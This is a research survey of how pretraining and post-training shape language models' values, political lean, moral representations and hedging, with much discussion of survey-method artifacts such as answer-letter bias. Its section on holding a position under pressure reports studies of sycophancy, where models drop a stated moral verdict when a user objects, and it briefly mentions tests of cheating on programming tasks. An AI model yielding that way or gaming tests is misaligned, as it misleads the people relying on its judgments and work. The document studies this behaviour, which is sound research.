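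The researchers turned the wins into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles a chess rating. If value $i$ has score $s_i$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

A lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. The scores are relative, so a value can rise in the ranking simply because others have fallen.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during reasoning fine-tuning, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because it used only tasks with checkable answers. Instruction fine-tuning, which included safety examples, raised values such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness, but DPO then lowered those values and raised others such as luxury and goal orientation.

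However, the researchers found that much of this may come from how often a model refuses. For some values, the sample answers that expressed the value most strongly were mainly refusals. For example, a model that declined to copy protected work would score highly on intellectual property rights. Across 12 leading commercial models, value scores often correlated strongly with refusal, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In a second test without refusals, the link weakened but did not disappear. A base model rarely refuses anything, so its "unsafe" ranking may reflect little more than its tendency to continue whatever text it receives. The change in Olmo may be largely in its willingness to comply rather than in many separate moral views.

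They also ran a shorter round of preference training twice, the second time swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The swapped version made Olmo more cautious and changed its values more than the original did. Both runs used the same pairs of answers, so the difference in how much the values changed probably reflects what the model had learned before. As in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, preference training had more effect when it reinforced the results of fine-tuning.

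Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the production models on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. This suggests that the later training stages contribute little to these behaviors in Gemini. But the fine-tuned and production models share the same pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much of the behavior comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

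Some researchers who study models' values now take precautions against the effects of fine-tuning. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a "value-neutral" fine-tuning set, made by discarding every example that a judge model considered relevant to any of 66 values and keeping 19,748 of the rest. The researchers were concerned that existing fine-tuning may substantially change the values a model expresses, though they offer this as a reason for caution, not as a measurement.

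### Holding a position under pressure

Consistency also includes whether a model keeps its position when a user objects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested this with 741 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the training of 30 open models. Huang and Cai used 240 short moral accounts, such as one from a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. For each account, they wrote a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" into the assistant's side of the conversation. They then had the user disagree and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than after a neutral remark.

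Most models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training. At the end of the first pretraining stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of dropping the verdict by 0.24. This increase reached 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, which added instruction-style text. Across 29 models, the median change between the base model and the finished assistant was only 0.11, and it could go in either direction.

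Post-training had much more influence on which accounts a model yielded on. Huang and Cai tried to predict each assistant's pattern of yielding from the patterns of earlier checkpoints. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing to what the checkpoint's unpressured answers already predict. For six assistants, the base model scored at most 0.15, while the assistant's own checkpoint after DPO scored 0.85 to 0.98. Another assistant built from the same base model scored at most 0.44. The base model predicted yielding better for five versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, scoring 0.33 to 0.94 on a pooled version of the measure. Fine-tuning and preference optimization seem to change patterns from pretraining that would otherwise partly survive.

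This is good evidence that assistants with the same base model can differ in where they hold firm under pressure, but weaker evidence about which side they take. The scores are designed to exclude what can be predicted from a model's answers without pressure, and those answers are closer to its stance.

### One-sided training

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what happens when post-training always favors the same side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for either side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. In the fine-tuning runs, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data, even when they had initially leaned the other way. The effect extended to questions about work and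 family, which the training data left out.

They also give a formula that helps explain why small imbalances in the training signal matter. In reward-based training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result for two answers $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting probabilities, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model chooses $A$ 20% of the time and $A$ earns just 0.1 more reward. With $\beta=10$, it ends up choosing $A$ about 40% of the time, so its starting lean still decides which answer is more common. With $\beta=50$, it chooses $A$ about 97% of the time. Under light training the stance depends on both pretraining and post-training, while under heavy training post-training almost entirely determines it.

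With more training, the models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they also failed to recognize which answer expressed the requested view. Training them only on recognition restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. This complicates the idea that post-training selects a voice, because heavy training seems to damage the other voices. But Dierking and colleagues' training was far more one-sided than a normal assistant's, and GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant when they started.

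### Political tests of base and conversational models

Early support for the post-training view came from political questionnaires. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The conversational models usually scored left of center. On the Political Compass Test, which scores each axis from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. The base models scored close to the center. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

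The base models' scores were also almost indistinguishable from those of random answers. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with how the software had classified the base models' answers only 56% of the time. Random answers pull a score toward the center, so if half of a model's recorded answers were random, a true score of −4 would appear as about −2. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive.

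In the same work, Rozado fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text, which moved its test scores left, and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, which moved its scores right. Both datasets are tiny next to a pretraining corpus, so the result is strong evidence that post-training can set a stance, but it doesn't establish that most assistants get theirs from ordinary post-training. Rozado noted that the lean could come from the pretraining corpus and appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. The persona account offers one explanation of how that could happen.

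In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three measures based on free text and tested 20 conversational and six base models. One measure compared the models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress. Another classified their policy recommendations as left, center or right, and a third scored how favorably they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three, the base models leaned left, but less than the conversational models. On the questionnaires, the base models again scored near the center.

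This weakens the claim that base models are politically neutral. It fits the idea that post-training amplifies an existing lean, but Rozado gives another explanation. Base models often write incoherently, which could hide a lean that was equally strong before tuning. A score that rises across training stages may therefore partly reflect the lean becoming easier to measure.

### Moral categories inside base models

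Supporters of the corpus view can reply that base models already contain moral structure. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for it in seven base models and their tuned versions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity on scenarios labeled with that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction associated with the concern. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with the concern lay further along its direction than other posts.

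The separation appeared in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, but it was sometimes small, and Yu and colleagues measured each one at the layer where it was largest. Tuning strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training reworks moral structure from pretraining rather than creating it.

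The presence of moral categories in a base model suggests that it learns something about morality before anyone tunes it, but a model can represent a moral distinction without favoring a side. A librarian can correctly shelve pamphlets for and against abortion without revealing a view on it. Similarly, a model could place a text that condemns a betrayal and a text that excuses it far along its loyalty direction, because both are about loyalty. Its stance depends on which text it makes more probable. A model needs these categories to predict sermons, campaign leaflets and family arguments, whether or not it leans toward a side, so under the post-training view, too, base models should have them.

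Yu and colleagues steered models' answers to a moral questionnaire. Adding a concern's direction to a model's internal activity made the answers give that concern more weight, and subtracting it made them give it less. This worked predictably for 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, including base models. The same representation can therefore support opposite answers, so finding it doesn't reveal which answer the model gives by default. Tuning strengthened the effect of steering in the Llama and Mistral models and weakened it by a factor of about two to four in the Qwen models. Post-training may influence stance partly by changing how much existing moral representations affect what the model writes.

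Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found separate directions for six moral concerns that formed early in the pretraining of base OLMo models. He also tested dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. He concludes that the model represents the tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment".

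The absence of a judgment would fit the post-training view well, but the experiment could not have detected one. The classifiers learned only to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, not approval of the nurse from disapproval. Testing for a default side would require a forced choice between those two responses.

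## The view that surveys of base models measure the questionnaire

Testing either the corpus view or the post-training view requires finding out what a base model favors, and researchers often use questionnaires written for people. Critics argue that a base model's answers depend mainly on the order and labels of the options, and only slightly on the question's content. If so, a survey could find a difference between models trained on two data mixtures that has no effect outside the survey, or miss one that readers would notice in ordinary text.

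### From questionnaire to answer probabilities

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers lay out a survey question like an unfinished exam question. They write the question, put each possible answer on its own line after a letter, and end with the word "Answer:". Of the model's probabilities for the next token, researchers keep those of the answer letters and rescale them so that they sum to 1. If $p_a$ is the model's probability for letter $a$, its survey response is

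$$P(a)=\frac{p_a}{\sum_b p_b},$$

where the sum covers all the answer letters. Suppose a question about raising the minimum wage offers "yes" as A and "no" as B, and the model gives A 24% and B 16%. The other 60% goes to tokens such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. The rescaled response is 60% yes and 40% no, even though the model mostly expected something other than a letter.

The method always produces an answer, so it avoids the invalid responses that Rozado often got from base models. It also takes little compute, because it gives the whole distribution of answers at once, without hundreds of sampled replies.

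### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare nine models with 60 US demographic groups. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Four models were base models, including two sizes of GPT-3, and the other five had further tuning. The answer letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, which the researchers considered reasonable.

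To compare a model with a group, they numbered each question's $N$ answers in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". They then calculated the Wasserstein distance $W$, the least movement that turns one distribution of answers into the other. Moving all the probability by one answer costs 1, so the largest possible distance is $N-1$. The alignment score is the average over questions of

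$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives some of the scores.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

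All four base models were closest to people who were moderate, had low incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than the base models did, because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and people within any group disagree more than that.

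Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled one another because they had all trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers. If they are right, surveys would be very useful for studying data mixtures, because a developer could change the sources, repeat the survey, and see whose opinions the model had moved toward.

Even these results gave reasons for doubt. The gaps between groups were small, at most about 0.04 for either base model in the table. Ada, with 350 million parameters, also matched all of these groups better than davinci, which is 500 times larger. It would be surprising if the much smaller model had learned more about American opinion.

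### Answer order and letter labels

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the method by giving 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models had 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base models from the GPT, Pythia, MPT and Llama families. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, so there is little doubt about how Americans answer them. About half of people say they are male, and very few say they gave birth in the past year. A model that reproduced the population's answers would therefore give "male" a probability of about half, and would give "no" a probability close to one when asked about a recent birth.

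To measure how divided a model is, they used normalized entropy. For a question with $k$ answers, it is

$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_i\log P_i}{\log k}.$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when every answer is equally likely. The entropy of people's answers varied greatly from question to question. Each base model had roughly the same entropy on every question, and larger models had higher entropy whatever the question was about.

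Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the labels. They asked each question with the answers in every possible order (or up to 5,000 orders for long lists), while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. Averaged over these orders, a model with no preference for a letter should choose A with probability $1/k$. They defined A-bias as the difference from that figure:

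$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{A})-\frac{1}{k}.$$

All the models had substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. To remove its effect, the researchers averaged the probability of each answer, such as "male", over all the answer orders. They call the result the adjusted response.

Take a question with two answers, "yes" and "no", and a model that gives A 80% whatever A stands for. With "yes" first, the survey finds 80% support. With "no" first, it finds 20%. The adjusted response is

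$$\frac{0.80+0.20}{2}=0.50.$$

The A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and it accounts for all of the apparent opinion. A researcher who used only the printed order would have reported a clear majority for "yes".

After adjustment, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question (normalized entropy close to 1), whatever the model's size or pretraining data. Eight other prompts, including one framed as an interview and one that described the survey, gave similar results. Entropy varied more in the tuned models, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

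Further tests on base models separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. Letter bias was more widespread and remained common in larger models, while position bias declined with model size. The researchers guessed that small models favor A because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they relabeled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favored "I" instead. Replacing the labels with letters such as R, S and N somewhat reduced letter bias but increased position bias.

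The corpus therefore affects the survey results through the frequency of single letters, which has nothing to do with opinion. Other features of the corpus could have similar effects. For example, lettered answers are common in quizzes and exams, where any letter may be correct, so spreading the probability evenly is a sensible prediction for a model that can't work out the answer. A mixture with more educational pages might change how a model handles this layout without changing any view it expresses elsewhere.

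A model can still lean one way when its answers are nearly uniform. One that gives "yes" a 60% probability after adjustment has a stance score of 0.2, which could matter when comparing mixtures, but its normalized entropy is 0.97. Entropy changes very little near its maximum, so researchers looking for small leans should examine the adjusted probabilities directly.

### Apparent agreement with a social group

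These results suggest another explanation for OpinionQA's findings. Imagine a model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four ordered answers. Suppose moderates divide 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% across the answers, while strong partisans divide 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%. The model's alignment score is 0.95 with the moderates and 0.72 with the partisans. It is also 0.72 with partisans on the other side, whose percentages are the reverse. The model appears moderate because moderates are more evenly divided, although its answers contain no information about the question.

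When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Pew polls, they found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it. The base models had seemed to represent low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the most evenly spread in the income, ideology and religion categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom OpinionQA had found poorly represented, gave the least evenly spread answers in their categories. The pattern also appeared in international surveys covering 60 countries.

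Santurkar and colleagues had checked their results by shuffling the answers, and the same groups still ranked highest. But this check can't detect the problem. The model described above always gives A 80%. If a group divides evenly between two answers, the model is 0.30 away from it in either order. If a group divides 90 to 10, the gap is 0.10 in one order and 0.70 in the other, or 0.40 on average. The evenly divided group looks closer overall, so shuffling once per question leaves the ranking of groups largely unchanged.

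The explanation fits tuned models less well. Before adjustment, three large tuned models (the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) didn't follow the pattern, so a shift toward particular groups after tuning may be partly real.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that pretraining data seems to have little effect on which group a model appears to represent. This finding is about the survey method, which can't distinguish base models trained on different corpora if they all give nearly uniform answers. Their ordinary writing may still differ in tone or stance.

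### Response biases unlike those of people

People are also sensitive to how survey questions are worded, so a model's sensitivity could in principle resemble theirs. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. Some changes were known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options or adding a "don't know" option. Others were typos and scrambled letters, which make little difference to people. None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five known biases, and the answers of all nine changed significantly with at least some of the typos.

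Letter bias can easily look like an opinion. People are usually readier to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. To measure this, Tjuatja and colleagues subtracted the percentage of "yes" answers to "forbid" questions from the percentage of "no" answers to "allow" questions. The base versions of Llama 2 scored about −60, −55 and −42, in order of size, far in the opposite direction from people. But "yes" was option A in both wordings. A model that chose A 80% of the time regardless of the question would score 20 − 80 = −60, about the same as the smallest Llama. The models may have favored "yes" or favored A, and the test can't distinguish the two, but neither preference would be a view about what to forbid.

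Typos in the questions moved the 13-billion-parameter base model's answers by about 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the test. A 5-point difference between models trained on two data mixtures would fall within the range that typos alone produce. The 70-billion-parameter version's answers moved by about 6 points at most. The tuned Llama models were usually more sensitive to typos than their base versions, so the problem is not limited to base models.

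### Asking in other ways

Defenders of surveys can accept all of this and change the method, most directly by letting the model answer in its own words. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and of Olmo 3 at two sizes. They gave the base models the start of an interview transcript, with a question and a space for the participant's reply, and collected 100 replies to each of 59 Pew questions about the economy. The model never saw the answer options. A second language model then sorted the replies into those options, and on average it could place 79% to 87% of them. Its labels matched a researcher's 74% of the time.

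The base models came closer to the public's answers than their tuned versions did in every condition, partly because the tuned models tended to repeat nearly the same reply. The comparison with a uniform spread is more relevant here. Across three base models and seven conditions (no stated group, or one of six groups such as Democrats), the base models beat the uniform spread in 20 of 21 cases on Wasserstein distance. They beat it in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the options are and counts how much probability is on the wrong ones:

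$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|.$$

With no group stated, the three models scored 0.236 to 0.253 on this measure, while the uniform spread scored 0.251. Grief-Albert and colleagues take the two results together to mean that the models put probability near the right answers when they miss the exact ones. This is plausible, but giving middling answers to every question could also improve the Wasserstein distance. The average human distribution across all the questions would be a better baseline than a uniform one.

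The evidence is stronger when the transcript first has the participant state a political or social identity. Pairs of groups that differ more among people also differed more in the models' replies, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 across 15 pairs. The differences in the replies were about 70% as large as those between the human groups. A model that ignored the content of the prompt couldn't produce this pattern. But the pattern shows that a base model can write as a Democrat or a Republican, which is little evidence of its default stance. Data mixtures should matter most when the prompt states no identity, which is also when the replies were least informative.

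The answer format may also explain why the base models Rozado tested leaned left in their writing but scored near the center on questionnaires. A weak lean that shows in ordinary prose could disappear when the model has to answer with a letter.

Another approach is to ask the same question in many wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did when they collected 2,160 answers for each statement. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people across paraphrases and related questions, and that base models were generally more consistent than tuned ones. Consistency alone doesn't refute the critics, because a model that gives nearly uniform answers to everything would also be consistent. The tuned Llama 3, like the human participants, was much more consistent about women's rights than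 about euthanasia. The base model showed no such pattern, which would be expected if the topic had little effect on its answers.

Researchers can also drop the answer letters and compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should stay the same". This removes letter bias, but a longer sentence or one with rarer words is less probable whatever the question is. Vocabulary-matched answer pairs reduce that problem. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight ways of getting closed answers from ten open-weight models on four political surveys, and found that the method significantly changed how well the answers matched those of people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) varied details as small as whether "very important" came first or last, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer, and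 concluded that surveys of cultural values in language models are unreliable.

Increasing model size alone doesn't solve the problem. The largest base model in the census study had 175 billion parameters, and its adjusted answers were still nearly uniform. Grief-Albert and colleagues also tried the letter method on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion model matched people best, while the 14-billion model did little better than a uniform spread, perhaps because it was more sensitive to answer position. Larger models may process a question better without being more likely to give the answer as a letter.

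### Personality tests

Personality questionnaires raise the same problems, and it is also unclear whom the answers describe. A typical item, from a version of the 44-item Big Five Inventory in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with five levels of agreement. In a base model's training text, the "I" in such a sentence could be anyone who fills in a form. The model's answer is a prediction about that person, and it may not correspond to any single respondent.

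*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied significantly less under repeated prompting on five of the six traits tested. This greater consistency may explain some of the difference in average scores. As in Rozado's political tests, random answers pull scores toward the middle, so a model's scores will move away from the middle when it starts to answer consistently, even if tuning has changed nothing else about its "personality".

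Even a stable questionnaire score may measure only how a model fills in questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' Big Five scores were internally reliable and, for most models, changed little between two ways of setting up the test. But the scores failed to predict what the models did in behavioral tasks.

Tice and colleagues gave a personality test to base models that differ in their pretraining data. The test, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five traits and three darker ones, such as narcissism. They asked every question in six layouts, which reduces the effect of formatting, and recorded the letter with the highest probability. But recording only the top letter discards the margin. If a model gives the four letters 28%, 25%, 24% and 23%, the test counts the answer as fully A, just as it would if A had 97%. When margins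 are this small, a slight difference in two models' preferences for certain letters can change many answers at once and make their personalities appear to differ.

### Comparing two mixtures

A simple calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model answers a share $c$ of two-option questions according to their content and the rest by letter habit. If it favors one side with probability $s$ when it uses the content, then its support for that side after averaging over answer orders is

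$$m = c\,s+\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

If two mixtures produce models with $s=0.70$ and $s=0.60$, both with $c=0.10$, their survey results are 52% and 51%, so a ten-point difference in stance shows up as one point. If both models instead have $s=0.70$, but the second mixture contains more quizzes and raises its model's $c$ from 0.10 to 0.50, the results are 52% and 60%. That eight-point gap looks like a difference in stance, but the models differ only in their skill at multiple choice.

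Questions with known answers, in the same layout, can help show how often a model uses a question's content. If a model uses the content on a fraction $c$ of two-option questions, always gets those right, and gets half of the rest right, its accuracy is $(1+c)/2$. Accuracy of 55% then implies $c=0.10$, and 75% implies $c=0.50$. Huang and Cai use a screen of this general kind and mark the checkpoints that fail it. Researchers should compare two models' opinions only if both pass the screen by a similar margin. Even then, a model may use the content of factual questions more readily than that of moral ones.

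The survey should also average over answer orders and labels, and include reversed statements so that a habit of agreeing doesn't count as support. Each question's result should hold up when researchers change these details, because an average over all questions can look stable while the answers to individual questions are mostly noise. Huang and Cai check that a finished model yields to pressure on the same moral accounts under both answer orders before trying to predict its pattern.

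Another test is whether answers to related questions change together. If a mixture changes a model's stance on welfare, its answers to several welfare questions should shift together, and a change in which answer letters it favors is unlikely to produce that. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small tuned model answer as members of ten social groups would. Fine-tuning on text from each group better matched people's answers to individual questions. Prompting the model to play a member of the group was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, though neither method did this well.

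Finally, the difference between mixtures has to exceed the ordinary variation between training runs. Which moral accounts a model yields on under pressure can change a good deal even within one run. Huang and Cai compared neighboring pretraining checkpoints from the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families. Using one checkpoint's pattern to predict the next one's usually removed only 1% to 13% of the error, beyond what the models' unpressured answers already predicted. Training several models on each mixture with different random seeds would show how much models differ when their data is the same. Any remaining difference should also appear in free text, where readers would encounter a change in tone or stance.

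## Whether hedging and tone can be measured apart from topic and vocabulary

Sampling free text from a base model avoids the problem of answer letters, but a change in the number of hedges in that text may reflect a change in topic. People hedge more about some subjects than others, and a new data mixture can change what a model writes about. If a model hedges more after developers add medical papers to its training data, its tone may have become more cautious, or it may just be writing about medicine more often.

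A model's overall hedging rate is a weighted average over topics, just as it is over registers. Suppose two models both use 15 hedges per 1,000 words on medicine and 5 on sport. If medicine makes up half of the first model's text and 20% of the second's, with sport making up the rest, their overall rates are 10 and 7. Calculating both rates with the same topic shares removes the difference. Researchers can get much the same result by giving both models the same prompts. Neither method helps, though, if the count includes topic words that aren't hedges.

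### Counting hedges with a word list

One carefully documented word list comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave four assistants 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault, and measured how confidently the assistants explained their verdicts. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". Their boosters, which express confidence, are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score is

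$$\text{net stance}=100\times\frac{\text{boosters}-\text{hedges}}{\text{words}}.$$

A 50-word explanation with one "clearly", one "seems" and one "may" scores 100 × (1 − 2) ÷ 50 = −2, or −20 per 1,000 words. The score excludes explanations of fewer than 20 words, where a single "maybe" would change the result by more than 5 points. Because the score subtracts one count from the other, an explanation with no markers and one with ten of each kind both get 0. Anyone studying only hedging needs the hedge rate instead.

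A marker doesn't count if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. So "not clearly wrong" doesn't count as confidence, but it also doesn't count as a hedge, which is how most readers would take it. The list also partly misses longer constructions such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

The hardest words to classify are those that look like hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", but read 200 randomly chosen uses and found that none was a hedge. Two thirds asserted a judgment, as in "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest described a feeling or reaction as reasonable. Counting these words as hedges could easily have produced a false result, because they occurred 1.6 to 4.3 times per 1,000 words, while the largest change in net stance the study found was 0.82 per 1,000.

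A list of hedging words that works for one register can fail in another. This list ignores capital letters, so it counts the month in "May 1998" as a hedge, along with "appeared in three films" and "her appearance". These errors should be rare in explanations of family arguments but common in encyclopedia entries, which mention many dates and careers. A researcher who used the list unchanged to test whether more encyclopedic text makes a base model hedge less could wrongly conclude that it makes the model hedge more, just because the model had started writing more biographies. Researchers can catch these errors by reading a sample of matches from every register they compare, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for theirs.

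Even an accurate count of hedges is a poor measure of how carefully a model reasoned about a question. Of three models that print their reasoning, QwQ-32B hedged the most, about 39 times per 1,000 words of reasoning. But only 14% of its reasoning traces contained a serious check of its conclusion, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Extracting hedges with a language model

A language model can find phrases that no list includes, such as "I wouldn't put money on it". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, split answers into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extract the uncertainty marker from each one. They labeled 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the extracted markers were correct and none had been missed, which is better than most word lists could manage. However, the samples came from tuned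 models told to use at most one marker per sentence, so the method would need a separate check on a base model's rambling prose. The count may also change if a different model does the extraction, whereas a word list gives the same count every time.

Liu and Cohan tested whether a marker has a stable meaning. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They averaged this confidence over all the sentences with a given marker. For GPT-5, the averages from one task predicted its confidence on new questions from the same task with a mean error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.26 on other tasks, so a marker such as "probably" can signal different levels of confidence depending on the task.

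The order of the markers was more stable, but mostly because unhedged sentences stayed at one end of the ranking. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Counting how many sentences contain a hedge is therefore safer than giving "perhaps" and "likely" different weights.

### Measuring tone

Measures of tone work in similar ways. Sentiment scores come from counting positive and negative words or from a classifier trained on texts people have rated. A common formality score adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text and subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Register studies count features such as contractions, questions, commands and first-person pronouns.

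Topic affects these measures even more than it affects hedge counts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compiled lists of harsh moral terms, which include any word beginning with "toxic", "control", "harm" or "hurt". These words usually express disapproval in a verdict on someone's boyfriend, but not in an article about controlling toxic waste, which would still score as harsh. Measures of formality have the same weakness, since a page that names many chemical compounds is full of nouns whatever its style. Contractions and second-person pronouns are probably the safest features, because a writer can use or avoid them on almost any subject.

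### Hedges on question-and-answer sites

Hedging also depends on what the writer is trying to do, even within a single source. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted how often five hedges and seven phrases of certainty appear in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile. Stack Exchange is a group of websites where users answer one another's questions, mainly technical ones. The table gives uses per million words.

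| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "it should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| Three other hedges | 25.8 | 65.3 |
| **All hedges** | **222.3** | **436.2** |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "it must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Five other certainty phrases | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| **All certainty phrases** | **279.6** | **103.7** |

Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, and certainty phrases were nearly three times as common in questions as in answers. When Zhou and colleagues read a sample of posts, they found that people asking questions often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and that "I think" in answers was often a polite way to correct someone.

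The finding about hedges is more robust than the finding about certainty. Without "I think" and "it should be", the remaining hedges are still two and a half times as common in answers as in questions. Without "I know", the certainty phrases occur about 34 times per million words in questions and 35 in answers, so that phrase accounts for the whole difference. People who ask technical questions probably write "I know" mostly to explain what they have already understood or tried.

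The weight a data mixture gives to "forums" therefore doesn't determine its hedging rate. If two developers gave Stack Exchange the same weight but one kept only the answers, that developer's training data would contain many more hedges. Filters that favor informative pages might have this effect unintentionally.

Zhou and colleagues had examined the corpus to explain why GPT-3 answered trivia questions more accurately after expressions of uncertainty than after expressions of certainty. They had inserted 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's", before the answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty. How common a phrase was did not seem to explain the difference, because how well the model predicted the phrases had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). They suggest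 that GPT-3 imitated its training text, where confident phrases come from people who don't have the answer.

This would fit the idea that a base model uses a hedge to predict what kind of text it is continuing. But the study included no model trained on a corpus with the pattern removed, so this explanation is still a guess. GPT-3 is also very old now, and the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

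### Hedging in base and tuned models

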